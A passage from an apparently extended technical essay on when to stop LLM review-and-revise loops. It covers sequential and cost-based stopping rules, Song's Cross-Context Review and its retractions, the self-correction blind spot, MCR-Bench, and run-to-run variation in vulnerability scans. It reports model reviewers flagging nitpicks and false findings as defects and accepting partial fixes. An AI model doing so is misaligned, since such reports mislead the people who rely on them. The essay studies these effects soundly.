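The same experiment offers evidence on whether asking a model for problems leads it to report them. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no answer. Others also asked for an explanation, or for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a repair to the code. On one benchmark, HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26 per cent of correct programs with the simplest prompt, 59 per cent when it had to explain, and 73 per cent when it also had to supply a fix. The corresponding figures were 26, 34 and 36 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 26, 23 and 34 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the longer prompts, the share of faulty programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 2.4 per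 cent to zero, a small improvement compared with the increase in correct programs it rejected.

The evidence is indirect because Jin and Chen asked models for a verdict, not a list of faults. A model with only a style complaint could still answer yes, so the experiment would undercount nitpicks. The results still support Anthropic's warning that a reviewer asked for gaps will usually report some, and they suggest that those gaps won't always be small. The size of the effect varied so much between models that anyone relying on the nitpick rule should test their own prompt on work they know to be sound.

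Some loops raise the reporting threshold each round, so that the reviewer reports every fault in round one, medium and high severity faults in round two, and only high severity faults in round three. Suppose the reviewer would find the same six low, three medium and one high severity faults every time, and nobody repairs any of them. The text stays the same, but the reports contain ten findings, then four, then one, which looks like convergence. To avoid this, the prompt should set the same reporting threshold every round, and the program should filter by severity afterwards and keep the full counts.

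### Watching the edits

If one round cuts detail from an explanation and the next restores it, the changes are probably matters of taste. A program can detect such reversals by saving every version, comparing the newest with all the earlier ones, and checking whether an edit deletes lines that a recent round added. Stopping when reversals appear assumes that no real defects remain. Reversals may also mean that two requirements conflict, in which case stopping is right but someone still has to settle the conflict.

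Successive drafts of prose rarely match exactly. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that repeated refinement changes a text quickly at first and then makes only small changes to punctuation and phrasing. It suggests stopping when the amount of change stays below a threshold for several consecutive rounds. *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and revises telescope proposals, adds a quality score. Its loop ends after three rounds, or earlier if successive drafts have a similarity above 0.90 and the score has improved by less than one point. Stopping early requires both conditions because random variation in one could end the loop too soon.

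Text similarity is a poor guide to correctness. Correcting a minus sign in a formula hardly changes the text, and rewording a paragraph may change much of it without fixing any errors. A model's score can also stop changing because the model no longer detects the remaining errors.

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a stability rule on debates in which seven model judges see one another's verdicts and may change their own. After each round, the method counts how many judges are right on each question and fits a smooth curve to the distribution of judges' accuracy. It stops the debate when the largest gap between the cumulative curves of successive rounds (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) stays below 0.05 for two rounds. One round below 0.05 isn't enough, because the gap can widen again. In one set of debates, it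 fell below 0.05 by round three, rose again, and settled only from round six.

The rule ended debates after two to eight of ten possible rounds, and stopping early lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But the judges often ended up either all correct or all wrong. On the BIG-Bench reasoning tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.7 per cent when the rule stopped it after seven rounds, 74.0 after ten, and 81.8 with a plain majority vote and no debate. The rule correctly detected that further debate would change little, but by then the debate had already lowered accuracy. The method also needs an answer key to count correct verdicts, which an ordinary review loop doesn't have.

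### Cost and outside checks

Under the cost rule, the loop stops when the next round is expected to save less than it costs, that is, when D × v < c. D is the number of defects the round is expected to find and repair, minus the number its edits are expected to create. v is the average loss from leaving a defect in, and c is the cost of running the round and checking its findings.

In the 20-defect document, round six should find 0.51 defects and round seven 0.40. Suppose a defect costs $50, a round costs $20 and edits create no defects. Round six is worth running because its expected saving is $25.50, but round seven would save just under $20, so the loop should stop after round six, with about 7.3 defects left. This decision is right if the figures are right. A user who estimates D from recent rounds will stop too early after one unlucky round. The average loss v also doesn't show when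 one defect costs a thousand times as much as the others.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, derived a fuller stopping rule that also counts the value of being able to continue after the next round. Their models wrote and rewrote programs, which a test suite scored from 0 to 1 for correctness, running time and memory use. The loop kept the best program so far after each attempt. They used 50 tasks to estimate how much another attempt improves a program with a given score, and found that the gain shrinks as the score rises. When the gain shrinks in this way, the best policy is to stop as soon as the score reaches a threshold that stays the same in every round. The threshold rises with the value placed on quality.

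On 50 other tasks, this rule gave a better balance of quality and cost than any fixed number of attempts from one to six, for all three models and at every weighting of quality against cost. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four attempts. The method works because tests supply the score and because a bad edit can't replace a better program. A loop that relies only on a reviewer's comments has neither advantage.

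Test suites, proof checkers and answer keys also make good stopping rules by themselves, because their results don't depend on the reviewer's judgment in a given round. Stopping when every check passes is too early if a defect lies outside the tests or the editing session has changed them, and too late if a test is itself wrong. Tests can also screen the reviewer's findings. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's suggested fix against tests to help show whether the complaint was sound.

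### A sequential test in full

Most formal stopping tests for language models set how many times to ask the same question. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced a rule that stops sampling once the leading answer is likely enough to stay ahead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) shows how to calculate that probability. If the two most common answers have v1 and v2 votes, the leader's true share of the votes between them has a Beta(v1 + 1, v2 + 1) distribution, and the rule computes the probability that this share exceeds one half. When the only four samples all give the same answer, the probability is 97 per cent. *CITE* (2026) offers a stricter test that certifies the most common answer at a stated error level, even when the user checks after every sample. The most common answer can still be wrong, and fresh sessions can produce the same false finding.

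*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) presents a test closer to a review loop. It adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to decide when three models should stop debating. After each round, another model call scores their agreement from 0 to 1.

1. Run about 40 debates on questions with known answers. Separate those that ended in a right answer from those that ended in a wrong one, and fit a Beta distribution to the agreement scores in each group. Call the two densities R(s) and W(s).
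2. Choose α, the acceptable chance of accepting a bad consensus, and β, the acceptable chance of rejecting a good one. Set an upper limit of ln((1 − β)/α) and a lower limit of ln(β/(1 − α)). With both at 5 per cent, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94.
3. Start a total at zero. After each round of a new debate, take the agreement score s and add ln(R(s)/W(s)) to the total. A score that is more typical of right answers raises it.
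4. If the total reaches the upper limit, stop and accept the answer. If it reaches the lower limit, stop and record that there is no useful consensus. Otherwise run another round.
5. After eight rounds, stop anyway, return the best available answer and label it "capped".

Suppose the scores of right answers follow a Beta(6, 3) distribution, with a mean of 0.67, and those of wrong answers follow Beta(3.5, 6), with a mean of 0.37. A first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the log-likelihood ratio, which ends the debate with the answer judged right. A first score of 0.20 adds −3.93, which ends it with the answer judged wrong. A first score of 0.60 adds only 0.9, so the debate continues. If the second score is 0.70, it adds 2.1 and takes the total just past the upper limit.

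On grade-school mathematics, the test stopped the debate after an average of 1.01 rounds and about four model calls, with 97 per cent of answers right. Five rounds of debate took 15 calls and got 99 per cent right. A single vote with no debate also got 99 per cent right and took only three calls, so most of the reduction in calls came from skipping unnecessary debate. With 200 questions, none of these differences in accuracy is statistically significant.

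On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the test ran to its cap on 99.5 per cent of questions and used more than twice as many calls as five rounds of debate. This happened because agreement scores barely differed between right and wrong answers. In the 40 trial debates, they averaged 0.93 when the models were right and 0.95 when they were wrong. The trial debates were therefore useful in themselves, because they showed before the main run that no rule based on this score could work.

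Morandi also simulated simpler rules. One that stopped when the score changed by no more than 0.05 between rounds was right 50.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance, against 98.3 per cent for the sequential test. The comparison favours the sequential test because the simulation drew each score independently, which makes a small change meaningless, and used the distributions that the test assumes. When scores had a round-to-round correlation of 0.6, the test's error rates rose to about 7 per cent, slightly above the 5 per cent target.

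The same arithmetic works for repeated review of an unchanged text. Suppose a user wants to distinguish flawless work from work with six defects. In each round, the reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of detecting each defect and makes one false finding on average. The expected number of findings per round is then 1.0 for flawless work and 1.6 for defective work. If both counts are Poisson, a round with x findings adds x × ln(1.6) − 0.6 to the evidence that defects remain. A round with no findings adds −0.6, so it takes five in a row to reach the lower limit. Even a round with one finding adds −0.13, slightly favouring the work, because this reviewer averages one false finding per round.

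At that rate, the test would need roughly 20 rounds on average to pass a flawless text. If someone checks the findings and discards the false ones, five rounds are enough. Spending money on checking findings may therefore improve the stopping decision more than spending it on extra rounds.

### How to test a rule

To test a stopping rule, an experimenter takes texts or programs as sound as possible, plants defects of varying type and difficulty, and leaves some copies untouched. The review loop then runs on each copy until the rule or the cap stops it. The experimenter counts the planted defects that remain, compares the final text with the original to see whether editing did any harm, and counts the rounds run after the last defect was gone. The untouched copies show how the rule behaves when there is nothing to find.

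One run reveals little about a stopping rule, because the reviewer's responses vary from run to run. With 100 runs, the margin of error on a share near 50 per cent is about ten percentage points. The experimenter can run every loop for, say, 20 rounds, save each version, and work out afterwards where each rule would have stopped. This saves money and compares all the rules on the same reviews and edits. If a rule has a threshold to tune, the experimenter should set it on one group of works and test it on another, as Hammar and colleagues did.

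A simple case can be worked out with probability theory instead of the runs. Suppose each work has five defects, each round has a 40 per cent chance of finding any given defect, the reviewer makes an average of 0.5 false findings per round, and every repair succeeds without doing harm.

| Rule | Average rounds | Rounds after the last defect was gone | Average defects left | Works with a defect left |
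|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rounds | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 50% |
| One clean pass | 3.9 | 0.7 | 1.08 | 55% |
| Eight rounds | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Two clean passes in a row | 7.9 | 3.5 | 0.26 | 19% |

Fixed numbers of rounds do better for almost the same amount of reviewing. A clean-pass rule stops some loops after one or two rounds that happen to miss the remaining defects, and it keeps others going because of false findings in work that is already sound. The example favours fixed numbers, since every work starts with the same number of defects and the experimenter chose the numbers to match the amount of reviewing under the other rules. If some works had 50 defects and others none, a clean-pass rule would run more rounds on the bad ones, while a fixed number would give every work the same number of rounds.

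However, the clean-pass rule is more likely to stop the loop early when defects are harder to find, which is when the work needs more rounds. If the chance of finding each of the five defects falls from 40 to 10 per cent, the first round is clean 36 per cent of the time, and the loop then stops with all five defects in place.

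## Experiments comparing fresh sessions with the session that wrote the work

Every stopping rule works better when one round has a good chance of finding each defect. People clear the context before a review because they expect a fresh session to find more defects than the session that wrote the work. The most direct test of this is Cross-Context Review, Song's experiment, which supplied the planted errors in earlier sections. Song published it in March 2026 and later withdrew most of the original claims in a revision.

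### How Cross-Context Review worked

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 works in Korean from fixed prompts: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each work, one for each of the five checks in the review prompt. For example, it changed a comparison in a function that counts business days so that Saturday counted as a working day. Of the 150 errors, 30 were critical, 60 major and 60 minor.

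Opus 4.6 then reviewed every work three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up that audits the same records, describes how the scoring program matched findings to planted errors. A finding counts as a match if it gets at least 2 points. It gets 3 points for naming the same line as the error, or 1 point for naming a line within five of it. It can get up to 4 more points based on the share of the error's keywords it contains, and 1 more for naming the right error type.

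This lenient rule counts a finding on the right line even if it describes a different problem. It also counts a finding a few lines away if it names the right type of problem, even if it shares no keywords. Song did not check the matches by hand.

| Condition | What the reviewer had besides the work | Findings per work | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Nothing | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
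| Single same-session review | The conversation that produced it | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original prompt | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second same-session review | The conversation and the first review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song computed F1 for each review and then averaged the scores, so the last column is not the harmonic mean of the two before it. The reviewer missed more than 70 per cent of the planted errors under every condition, and the fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than a single same-session review.

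### What the revision withdrew

The first version reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, and that the ranking held in every run. The significance tests, however, used only the first run. The scores by run look quite different:

| Condition | F1, run 1 | F1, run 2 | F1, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Single same-session review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
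| Fresh session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second same-session review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The fresh session came first only in run 1. It matched 56 of the 150 errors in run 1, 37 in run 2 and 29 in run 3. If each error had a stable chance of detection and sessions found errors independently, the standard deviation of a run's total would be at most about 5.4 errors, or somewhat more if a good session tends to find several at once. The fall from 56 to 29 is therefore hard to explain by chance. Something probably differed between the runs, but Song's records aren't detailed enough to identify it.

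Those records are the other reason for the revision. The session that launched the reviews also transcribed them into structured files, and no raw model output survives. For the third run of single same-session reviews, 92 per cent of the descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run because he could not confirm the descriptions were unedited model output. He describes the other runs as unverified.

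Without that run, Song averaged each work's scores over the remaining runs and corrected for making three comparisons. The adjusted p-value for the fresh session's advantage is 0.004 against a second same-session review, 0.057 against the fresh session with the request, and 0.26 against a single same-session review. Including the excluded run would bring all three below 0.05, so the claim that a fresh session beats ordinary self-review depended on a run that nobody can verify.

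The corrected p-value for the comparison with the request condition rises from 0.043 to 0.057, even though the data for that comparison did not change. It rises because the correction for multiple comparisons depends on the other p-values, and one of those changed. It would be unwise to read much into which side of 0.05 the result falls on.

Song also withdrew the first version's breakdown of the fresh session's advantages by type of work, severity and type of error. In the revised figures, the fresh session found more of the critical errors than a single same-session review (40 per cent against 32) but fewer of the major (29 against 32) and minor ones (18 against 22). He did not test any of these differences.

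These results don't show that the two kinds of review are equally good. One condition's score can move by 13 points between runs, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a real advantage of three or four points.

### Doubts about the result that survived

Even the remaining claim, that a second review works better in a fresh session than in the old one, is uncertain because of the prompts. According to Song's follow-up, the script for the second same-session review asked the model to check the work again from the beginning, "focusing especially on parts you did not point out before". Song seems to have scored only the second report, since it has no more findings than a single review. If so, a model that followed the instruction by leaving out errors it had already reported would be marked as missing them.

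A fairer comparison pools both reports. In run 1, the first and second same-session reviews together matched 53 of the 150 errors. Pairs of fresh reviews matched between 45 and 64, depending on which runs Song paired, so the two approaches are hard to tell apart on coverage. The second same-session review still had lower precision, but a prompt that steers the model away from its strongest findings could also cause that. The same-model sessions may have received different prompts from those described here, which come from the script, because nobody recorded what was actually sent.

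The conditions also differed in review language. In the revised paper, Song says that fresh sessions reviewed in English while same-session reviews stayed in Korean. English might help the model reason, but it may also lower scores because the matcher compares findings with Korean keywords, so the direction of the overall effect is unknown. Song argued that language could not explain everything, because the fresh session with the request also reviewed in English and scored lower. The follow-up undermines this argument by reporting that in run 1, 20 of the 30 fresh reviews were in English, while reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean.

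The scores also depend on the matcher. For his multi-round experiment, Song improved the matcher's handling of Korean word endings and allowed partial matches, and the score for a single fresh review rose from 28.6 to 37.6 per cent. He attributes the rise to the matcher because the old reviews score about the same as the new ones when he rescores them. The nine-point rise is larger than the 6.9-point gap between the fresh session and the second same-session review. If the conditions differ in language, a better matcher may not raise all their scores equally.

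One author designed, ran and analysed the study, which has not been peer-reviewed and counts a correct report of an unplanted mistake as a false finding. The model inserted the planted errors in other sessions after writing the works, so the original conversation contained no argument in their favour. A model that had reasoned its way to a bad design earlier in a session might defend it much more strongly than the model in this study defended errors it had never chosen.

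The fresh session given the request saw none of the rest of the conversation, yet it scored 23.8 per cent, against 27.1 for the reviewer that had all of it (Song did not test this difference). This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the production conversation makes reviews worse. Song suggests that any trace of the production context may be enough to bias a review, but then the whole conversation, which includes the request, should do at least as much harm as the request alone. The fresh session's prompt also differed in telling the reviewer that an AI had written the text.

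Clearing the context also made little difference to what the model noticed. The follow-up measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of findings in both divided by the number in either. A fresh review and a same-session review overlapped by 59.9 per cent on average, compared with 52.2 per cent for two fresh reviews.

### The self-correction blind spot

Song proposes several reasons why a fresh session should help, but his experiment measures none of them. The reason with the most evidence is the self-correction blind spot. It differs from a blind spot as defined earlier because the model can find the error but fails to correct it when the error appears in its own output.

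Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors in two places. In one condition a wrong statement stood in the user's message, and in the other it stood at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If A_own and A_user are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer, the blind spot is

1 − A_own / A_user

A blind spot of 0 means that the model recovers from its own errors as often as from the user's, and a blind spot of 1 means that it never recovers from its own. For example, a small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 90.6 per cent of very simple errors when they came from the user and 46.2 per cent when they were its own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 0.49.

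The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from slips in simple sums to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. Tsui found a blind spot of 52.5 per cent in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4. In reasoning models the blind spot was small and sometimes negative. For example, a larger DeepSeek-R1 derivative recovered slightly more often from its own errors in school mathematics (91.6 per cent) than from the user's (88.9 per cent).

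Tsui traces the effect to training data. In the usual collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", whereas typical examples written by reasoning models contain 30 to 170. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, cut the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) starts from these results and looks for a formal account of why producing a token should suppress the ability to detect that it is wrong.

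Moving the work to a new session probably recovers less than 64.5 per cent of the errors a model would otherwise miss. Tsui did not ask the models to check anything, whereas a same-session review begins with that request, which may have much the same effect as "Wait". Models also respond differently to natural mistakes than to inserted ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. This is a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to correct, but it is also the more realistic estimate of what changing the apparent source achieves.

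The last problem is with Song's experiment. According to his script, the request for a same-session review repeated the whole work in the user's message, so both the fresh and the same-session reviewer received the text as something the user had supplied. Even if Opus 4.6 has a self-correction blind spot, this design was unlikely to reveal it.

### Self-preference, anchoring and long contexts

On self-preference, Song relies on Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who reported in 2024 that models recognise their own writing and rate it above other text. A fresh session of the same model should help only as far as the preference comes from being told who wrote the text. If the model recognises its own style, it can do so in any session, and a different model would have to do the review.

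Song's follow-up compared Opus 4.6 with reviewers that used another company's model, on the same 30 works. GPT-5.4, given only the work, reached an F1 of 32.1 per cent, against 28.6 for a fresh session of Opus 4.6, but the difference was not significant. On tutorials, all six conditions with another company's model scored higher than all four with Opus 4.6. On code, a fresh session of Opus 4.6 scored 40.7 per cent, against 37.2 for the best outside reviewer. If Opus 4.6 were generally lenient towards its own work, the results would not show this pattern. But this is weak evidence either way, because the models also differ in ability and the planted errors did not come from the writing session.

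Anchoring means that early information influences later judgements too much. Lou and Sun reported the effect in language models in 2025, and Song argues that a model's first draft becomes the anchor for its own review. This is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment in which the writing session made a wrong decision and gave reasons for it. Cross-Context Review has no such cases because it planted its errors after the work was written.

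A same-session reviewer could also do worse simply because its context is long. Song cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that models use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at either end, and a 2025 report from the company Chroma, which found that performance declined with longer inputs across 18 models. A work session of 50,000 tokens would be long enough to show this effect, but Song's works were short pieces from fixed prompts, and if their conversations held little else, they were probably far too short.

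The evidence for these causes is also getting old. The newest commercial model Tsui reports on is Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, and Song takes the other three effects from studies published in 2024 and 2025. All of this predates Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Tsui found almost no blind spot in reasoning models, so the effect may not be large in the models people now use for review.

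### What the reviewer loses

Clearing the context removes the user's requirements, the reasons for unusual choices and the record of what earlier reviewers reported. Without the requirements and reasons, a reviewer may report a deliberate choice as a mistake. Cross-Context Review shows no sign of this problem, since precision was higher in the fresh session, but the works it tested were each generated from a single prompt and so contain few deliberate choices that need explaining.

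Song's multi-round experiment gives some indication of whether a record of earlier rounds helps a later reviewer. One reviewer read the work and asked questions about it, and a separate session that saw only the work and the questions answered as the author. A second reviewer then received the work, the questions and the answers. Per work, this reviewer found 0.37 planted errors that the first had missed and added 3.24 false findings. A second reviewer without this record found 0.43 such errors and added 4.47 false findings.

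The reviewer without history found slightly more new errors but produced considerably more noise. It also repeated the first reviewer more often, with 5.6 duplicate findings per work over the two rounds, compared with 3.7 for the reviewer with history. The condition without history was run only once, so the small difference in new errors could easily be chance. The difference in duplicates is expected, since a reviewer cannot deliberately avoid repeating findings it hasn't seen.

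Seeing earlier exchanges can also distract a reviewer. In a pilot, the second reviewer sometimes criticised the author's answers instead of the work, and in one case three of its four new findings were about the answers. Telling it to treat the answers only as reference reduced false findings from 11.4 to 10.5 per work, so most false findings had another cause.

### MCR-Bench and the errors that come with history

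Song's exchanges lasted two rounds. The best evidence for longer histories is MCR-Bench, the benchmark introduced in *From Static to Dynamic*. It contains 2,269 pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers discuss before a project accepts them) from GitHub projects in five programming languages. Each went through two to ten rounds of comments and revision, with an average of 3.8.

To build the answer key, a language model listed the defects that human reviewers had raised in each round, linked reports of the same defect across rounds, and labelled each defect as new, open, resolved or reopened. The researchers ran this process three times and kept only the pull requests on which all three runs agreed. Two experienced developers then checked each of those, and a third settled disagreements. The key still contains only defects that human reviewers noticed, so if a model reports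 a real fault they overlooked, it is counted as a false finding, as in Song's experiment. About 22 per cent of the defects in the key are trivial, such as misspellings, and would count as nitpicks in a normal review loop.

In each round, the tested model received the pull request description, linked issue reports, the current code changes and the discussion so far. GPT-5.2 Pro judged whether the model's comments identified the listed defects. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall F1 at 0.551, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 0.542, and Qwen3 Max had the lowest at 0.357. Scores by round start at round two because round one has no history.

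| Model | F1, round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

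Scores decline unevenly over the rounds. GPT-5.2 scored 0.62 in round seven and 0.60 in round nine, about the same as in round two. The round-ten scores are almost useless because several models have exactly one third, which suggests that very few pull requests lasted that long.

*From Static to Dynamic* attributes the decline to the growing history. That may be right, but the later rounds probably also contain harder cases, because a pull request reaches round eight only if the developers couldn't settle it earlier. The benchmark can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't have the model review the same code without the discussion. Such a test would also need careful scoring, because human reviewers describe some of the defects that the model is supposed to report in the discussion it would no longer see.

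The error analysis is more useful for deciding what to keep between rounds. Four programmers sorted the models' false findings and missed defects by cause. The shares in the table below come from their analysis, and the last column is an inference about what would happen without the history.

| Error | Share | Probable effect of a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved defect raised again as new | 32.5% of false findings | Mostly cured |
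| Over-reviewing: suggestions or speculation reported as defects | 27.8% of false findings | No better, possibly worse |
| Project's conventions misunderstood | 22.4% of false findings | Worse if only the discussion explained them |
| Version or compatibility limits ignored | 12.1% of false findings | Worse if only the discussion stated them |
| Unresolved defect forgotten | 25.1% of misses | Cured only if the reviewer finds it again |
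| Effect on a distant part of the code missed | 23.4% of misses | Little change |
| Fault in meaning or specification missed | 22.3% of misses | Little change, or worse without the requirements |
| Partial fix accepted as complete | 15.2% of misses | Probably better |
| Developer's assurance accepted without checking | 6.5% of misses | Probably better |

A fresh context is most likely to help with resolved defects. A reviewer that sees only the current code has no old comment to repeat and no old version to confuse with the new one. This confusion is also the main error when models label a defect's status. Of the wrong labels they gave to correctly identified defects, 38 per cent were for resolved defects that they called new. A fresh reviewer should also be less likely to mistake a partial fix for a complete one, because it hasn't been told that a fix was made.

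A model over-reviews when it treats optional improvements as faults, which it can do with or without a history. If the developers rejected a suggestion in round two, a reviewer with no memory of that may make it again in every later round. The extra false findings from Song's second fresh reviewer also suggest that a fresh session doesn't prevent over-reviewing. Such findings can prolong a loop that stops only after a clean pass.

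Forgotten defects are the hardest case to judge. A fresh reviewer has no earlier reports to forget, but it has to find each defect again, and several rounds in a row may miss one that an earlier round reported. Keeping the list of open defects outside the reviewing session avoids this. The reviewer still reads the work without the earlier discussion, and after each round a separate session checks every open entry against the current text.

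## How far repeated reviews of the same unchanged work agree

A fresh reviewer often reports a different set of defects even when the work has not changed. Researchers measure this by giving one model the same prompt and text many times.

### Ten identical scans of one program

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment of this kind in *The History Is the Detector*. They took an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, and used fixed rules to select 8,115 places in its code that might contain a security flaw. They then had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each place was faulty, and repeated the judging ten times with the same model, instructions and batches.

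The ten runs each reported a similar number of places, between 125 and 147, but their lists differed. Of the 243 places that at least one run reported, 56 appeared in all ten runs, 132 in two to nine runs, and 55 in only one. A typical run contained 55 per cent of the combined list. Three runs together contained 76 per cent on average, and five contained 86 per cent. Agreement looks much higher when all verdicts are counted, because the model gave 93 per cent of the 8,115 places the same verdict all ten times. Nearly all of those were places it always judged harmless, which don't appear in a list of findings.

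As with the 20-defect document, applying capture-recapture to two of these runs gives an estimate that is far too low. On average, a second run added 32 places to the first run's 134, so the two shared about 102. The two-sample formula then gives an estimated total of 134²/102, or about 176, but ten runs reported 243. Using a variant of Chao's method on all ten runs, Wu and colleagues estimate that the model would eventually report about 302 places.

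Nobody knows how many of the 243 are real flaws, because the researchers did not test the Pillow findings by running the code. They followed up 2,125 findings from the same system on 14 other projects. They rejected 1,099, saw the reported behaviour in a running program for 644, and supported the other 382 only by reasoning from the code. If Pillow is similar, about half of its findings may be false.

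Pillow's developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in this version. The fixed rules never selected 14 of them and a filter discarded two more, so the model was shown only five. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four, at a cost of about $1,600. Most of the 17 missed vulnerabilities were never shown to the model. An ordinary review loop has the same problem if the user leaves a file out of the context.

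The model's changes of verdict also came in clusters. It judged places in small batches that shared a rule and a source file, and the changes had a correlation of 0.71 within a batch and zero between batches. One mistaken judgement about how a file works can therefore hide several flaws, so a clean report on that file is weaker evidence than the number of places checked would suggest.

### Which findings recur

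Snyk (2026), a company that sells security software, ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. The reference list was the 44 vulnerabilities its own scanner had reported in them. Counting each configuration separately, 158 different findings matched the list, and 134 of these appeared in all five runs. Another 161 did not match, of which 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

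| Claude model and effort setting | Average recall | Matched findings seen in all five runs | Extra findings | Extra findings seen only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 68.0% | 100% | 5 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, high | 68.2% | 96.2% | 6 | 16.7% |
| Opus 4.7, max | 71.4% | 74.3% | 36 | 47.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 80.9% | 80.6% | 60 | 61.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 81.3% | 80.6% | 54 | 46.3% |

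Opus 4.6 at medium effort was the most consistent reviewer but had the lowest recall. It found the same listed vulnerabilities in all five runs, so rerunning it gained nothing. Sonnet's reports varied more, and a second run could add both real vulnerabilities and false findings.

Part of the contrast between matched and extra findings probably comes from the scoring. A finding matched the reference list if it had the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong place, but two extra findings counted as the same only if they had the same file and line. The reference list also came from the vendor's own product.

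A recurring finding shows what the reviewer tends to report, but it may still be false. In one of Snyk's applications, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could inject commands into a database query, although the function only printed the query and returned an empty list. In another, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that was missing from the reference list, and Snyk believes this one is probably real.

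Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes an earlier test on larger programs. Semgrep, another security company, gave a coding agent the same prompt three times on each of three web applications, asking it to find places where a user could open someone else's records by changing an identifier. On one application the runs returned 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. In the company's main test, Claude Code had found ten real flaws of this type in the same application, with no false findings, so the run with three findings must have missed most of them. Across 11 applications and six types of flaw, however, Semgrep's staff judged 86 per cent of Claude Code's findings and 82 per cent of Codex's to be false.

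Newer models' results still vary between runs. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found no model that gave consistent results over three runs, although Gemini came close. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings differed by up to 30 per cent between runs, though that is a vendor's summary figure.

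Repeated reviews can vary even when the temperature, which controls random sampling, is set to zero. In *Measuring Determinism in Large Language Models for Software Code Review*, Klishevich, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2025) used this setting to ask four models the same five questions about 70 code changes five times, clearing the context before each run. The correlation between runs for maintainability ratings was 0.55 for GPT-4o, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.00 for Llama 3.2. These results are for ratings rather than lists of defects, so they are only indirect evidence about review loops.

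Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows how easily this variation can be mistaken for a benefit of extra review. Kwon's pipeline reviewed eight pieces of code with planted defects, three times each. Two versions of the pipeline sent the same first-round prompts, yet one found the defect in 15 of 24 reviews and the other in 20. A second pass raised the 20 to 22, while a separate single-pass version found 14. The difference between 22 and 14 gives p = 0.017 in an ordinary significance test, which treats the 24 reviews as independent. But the three reviews of the same code tended to succeed or fail together, and when Kwon treated each piece of code as one observation, p rose to 0.0625. Within the same runs, second passes added only two or three finds to the first, all on one piece of code, and lost none.

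Kwon's data also suggest that many defects were either easy or nearly impossible for a given version of the review process to find, leaving fewer in between for repeated reviews to catch. The experiment tested four versions on eight pieces of code, with three reviews for each of the 32 combinations. In 21 combinations, the three reviews either all found the defect or all missed it. If each version's chance of finding the defect had been the same for all eight pieces of code, about 14 combinations would have come out that way.

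### From a detection rate to a number of runs

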